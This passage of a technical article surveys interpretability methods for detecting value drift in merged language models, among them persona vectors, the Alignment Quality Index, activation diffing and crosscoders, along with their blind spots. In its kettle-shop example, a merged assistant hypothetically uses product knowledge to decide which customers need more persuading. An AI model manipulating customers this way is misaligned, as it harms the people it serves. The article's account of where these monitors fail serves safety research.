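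A model's position on the axis partly predicted whether it would answer harmfully. In one experiment, a model first played a role and then received a harmful request. The further its first reply was from the assistant end, the more often it then answered harmfully, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models at the assistant end very rarely did so. But distance alone doesn't show what kind of character the model has taken on, since *angel* and *demon* were about equally far from the assistant and the demon was more harmful.

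The models' positions also depended heavily on what the user had just written. Coding conversations kept them near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away from it. Tests should therefore give the merged model and its components the same user messages, including some of the kinds that cause drift.

Lu and colleagues studied three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, but didn't compare any merge with its parents. They report that Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to detect shifts caused by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is closer to merging, but a fine-tuned model has only one predecessor to compare with. For the shop, the assistant axis would probably be too coarse, because a salesperson and a consumer adviser are both close to the usual assistant. A persona vector for pushing would suit the kettle question better.

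### Separating safe prompts from unsafe ones

The Alignment Quality Index, which Roy and colleagues built into AlignMerge, measures how clearly a model's activations separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*, combine two older measures of how well points form clusters. Suppose there are *n* prompts in two groups, *D* is the distance between the groups' averages, and *W* is the sum of the squared distances from each prompt to its own group's average. The Xie–Beni index is

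XB = *W* / (*n* × *D*²)

which is small when the groups are tight and far apart. The Calinski–Harabasz index, CH, divides the scatter between the groups by the scatter within them, multiplied by *n* − 2, so it is large when the groups are well separated. By default, the Alignment Quality Index is

AQI = 0.5 × (1/XB) + 0.5 × CH

Suppose two safe prompts have activations of 1 and 3, and two unsafe ones have 7 and 9. Then *W* is 4, *D* is 6, 1/XB is 36 and CH is 18, so the index is 27. If a merge moves the unsafe prompts to 5 and 7, the index falls to 12.

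When the groups are the same size, as in Borah and colleagues' test set, CH always equals 1/XB multiplied by (*n* − 2)/4. Combining the two measures therefore adds no information, although they say that CH and XB capture different things, one local and one global. The multiplier grows with the number of prompts, so unscaled scores are comparable only between test sets of the same size.

The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. The safe prompts come from a test of academic knowledge, with questions such as when the Battle of Hastings took place, while the unsafe ones come from collections of harmful requests. A network could separate these by topic or style without representing safety. The method also learns each layer's weight by training on examples of both classes to push them apart, so it partly creates the separation it measures. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that topic could produce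 false clusters. Matched pairs, such as how to recognise a phishing email and how to write one, could reduce this risk.

Even a separation that reflects harm would show only that the model recognises harmful requests, so a model that helped with every one of them could still score very well.

The evidence that the index tracks alignment comes from four conditions based on Llama-2-Chat 7B. One of these reused the first model but gave it attack prompts. The index and the behavioural scores ranked the four conditions in the same order. In another test, further training on ordinary conversations lowered the index from 0.85 to 0.68, while the two behavioural scores fell by only 0.01 each. Borah and colleagues interpret this as an early warning of worse outputs, but they don't show that the outputs later got worse, so it could equally have been a false alarm.

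Roy and colleagues add little independent support, since four of the five also worked on the paper that introduced the index.

### Subtracting one model's activations from another's

The methods so far need someone to decide what to look for. Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find out what changed, so it could reveal a difference that nobody had thought to test for.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that a very simple comparison of activations works surprisingly well. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across the texts. To interpret the average difference, they inserted it into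 the model during a neutral prompt to see which words became likely, and separately added it to the activations while the model wrote.

For a model trained to love cats, the likely words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, adding the difference produced a pitch for high-growth stocks in response to a request for a joke. The text that produced these differences was unrelated to cats or finance.

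The researchers tested the method on 33 models with known training aims. An AI agent that saw the results and could give the models five prompts identified the broad aim of 91% of them. An agent without the results identified 39%, even with 50 prompts. The traces also remained readable when the researchers compared the models with the base model from before chat training, although this made the total difference between the models much larger.

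The traces seem to be a kind of overfitting. Every training example had the same subject, so the network could improve by representing that subject all the time. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text stopped the agents from reliably identifying the aim. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

Kim and colleagues made their parent models easier to merge by including examples from the other speciality, which may also remove these traces. Merging could weaken them too, with an equal average carrying each parent's trace at half strength if activations change roughly in proportion to weights. An engineer should therefore first check that the traces are readable in the components, and subtract each component's activations, as well as the base model's, from the merged model's. Even a readable trace may reveal only a subject. For example, finding the word "kettle" in the shop's merged assistant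 wouldn't show whether the assistant is inclined to sell one.

### Shared dictionaries

An average difference can hide a change that occurs in only a few situations. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, break the activations of two models into many concepts. Training produces a shared dictionary in which each concept has one direction for each model. Only a few concepts are active on any piece of text, and the sum of their directions for each model should approximate that model's activations.

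If a concept matters to only one model, its direction in the other should shrink to nothing. For a base model and its chat version, researchers measure this with

score = 0.5 × [1 + (chat length − base length) / larger length]

A score of 1 means the concept has a direction only in the chat model, 0 means it has one only in the base model, and 0.5 means the two directions are equally long. If the chat model's direction has length 2 and the base model's has length 1, the score is 0.75.

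Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that a score near 1 can be misleading. The original training method penalises long directions, which creates two kinds of false difference. In the first, a concept is present but weaker in the base model, and the penalty shrinks its direction there to zero. In the second, the dictionary represents the concept in the base model through other entries, so the concept wrongly appears to be absent.

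In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, most of the 3,176 concepts that the original training method assigned to the chat model alone failed later checks. BatchTopK, a training method that keeps only the most active concepts and doesn't directly penalise vector length, produced far fewer false differences. The remaining concepts were often easy to interpret. Some responded to particular kinds of harmful request, and one responded to users stating something false.

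Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the difference in behaviour the dictionary captured by adding its concepts to the base model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. This closed 78% of the gap to the chat model's word probabilities near the start of a reply, but only 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the dictionary missed accounted for at least as much of the difference.

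A crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that has become active in new situations, which is a particular problem for detecting value drift. Suppose the protective assistant uses a concept of danger when a product is faulty, and the merged assistant uses the same concept when a customer hesitates to buy. The drift is entirely in when the concept becomes active. To find it, an engineer would have to compare the conversations that activate the concept in each model.

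### From surviving structure to surviving behaviour

A component's behaviour may not survive a merge even if a probe, direction or concept from that component still works in the merged model. Choudhary and colleagues found merges that kept most of the attention heads needed for grading but could hardly grade. In Sigrist and Waldis's experiments, merged models encoded more about language than their parents but did worse on the benchmarks than at least one parent.

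A merged model may also use the same information for a different goal. A probe might detect, with 95% accuracy in both the protective assistant and the merged one, that the kettle warranty is poor value. The protective assistant uses that knowledge to warn the customer, while the merged assistant could use it to decide which customers need more persuading. The probe detects only the knowledge, so it can't distinguish between these uses.

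A concept can also appear lost when the merged network still has it. A crosscoder may represent the concept with other entries, and a probe on the last layer can miss information held in an earlier layer.

A better test is to change the structure and see whether behaviour changes too. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations towards the assistant end of their axis, the models became much less likely to comply with prompts that asked them to play a harmful persona, which is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour in those models. In the shop, the engineer could remove the direction for protecting customers from the protective assistant's activations. If its rate of recommending the warranty rose from 10% to 60%, the direction would clearly matter there. If removing it from the merged assistant changed nothing, the merged network would still contain the direction but would no longer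 rely on it for that decision. The engineer still has to choose the prompts, so this test has some of the same limits as behavioural testing.

### Cost, access and false alarms

All of these methods need access that customers of a closed model don't have. The costs in the table are rough estimates for an engineer who already has working copies of the models.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Likely false alarm |
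|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing task vectors | Weights of the parents and the base | Very low | Vectors of unequal length that would still merge well |
| Probes | Activations of every model, labelled text | Low | Information that has moved to another layer or form |
| Persona vectors, assistant axis | Activations of every model, many sample replies | Moderate | A shift caused by different user messages |
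| Alignment Quality Index | Activations of every model, safe and unsafe prompts | Moderate | Weaker separation by topic while refusals stay intact |
| Activation differences | Activations of both models, ordinary web text | Low | Traces of a subject or format with no change in values |
| Crosscoders | Activations of both models, a large body of text for training | High | Shared concepts that seem to belong to one model |

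How the systems were combined also limits which detection methods work. Pooling two system prompts leaves the weights unchanged, so comparing weights will find nothing, but an engineer can still compare activations under each prompt and under both together. If a distilled student has a different architecture from its teachers, their weights and activations don't correspond one to one, so the engineer can't simply subtract them. Probes still work, because the engineer can train one on each model separately and compare their accuracy.
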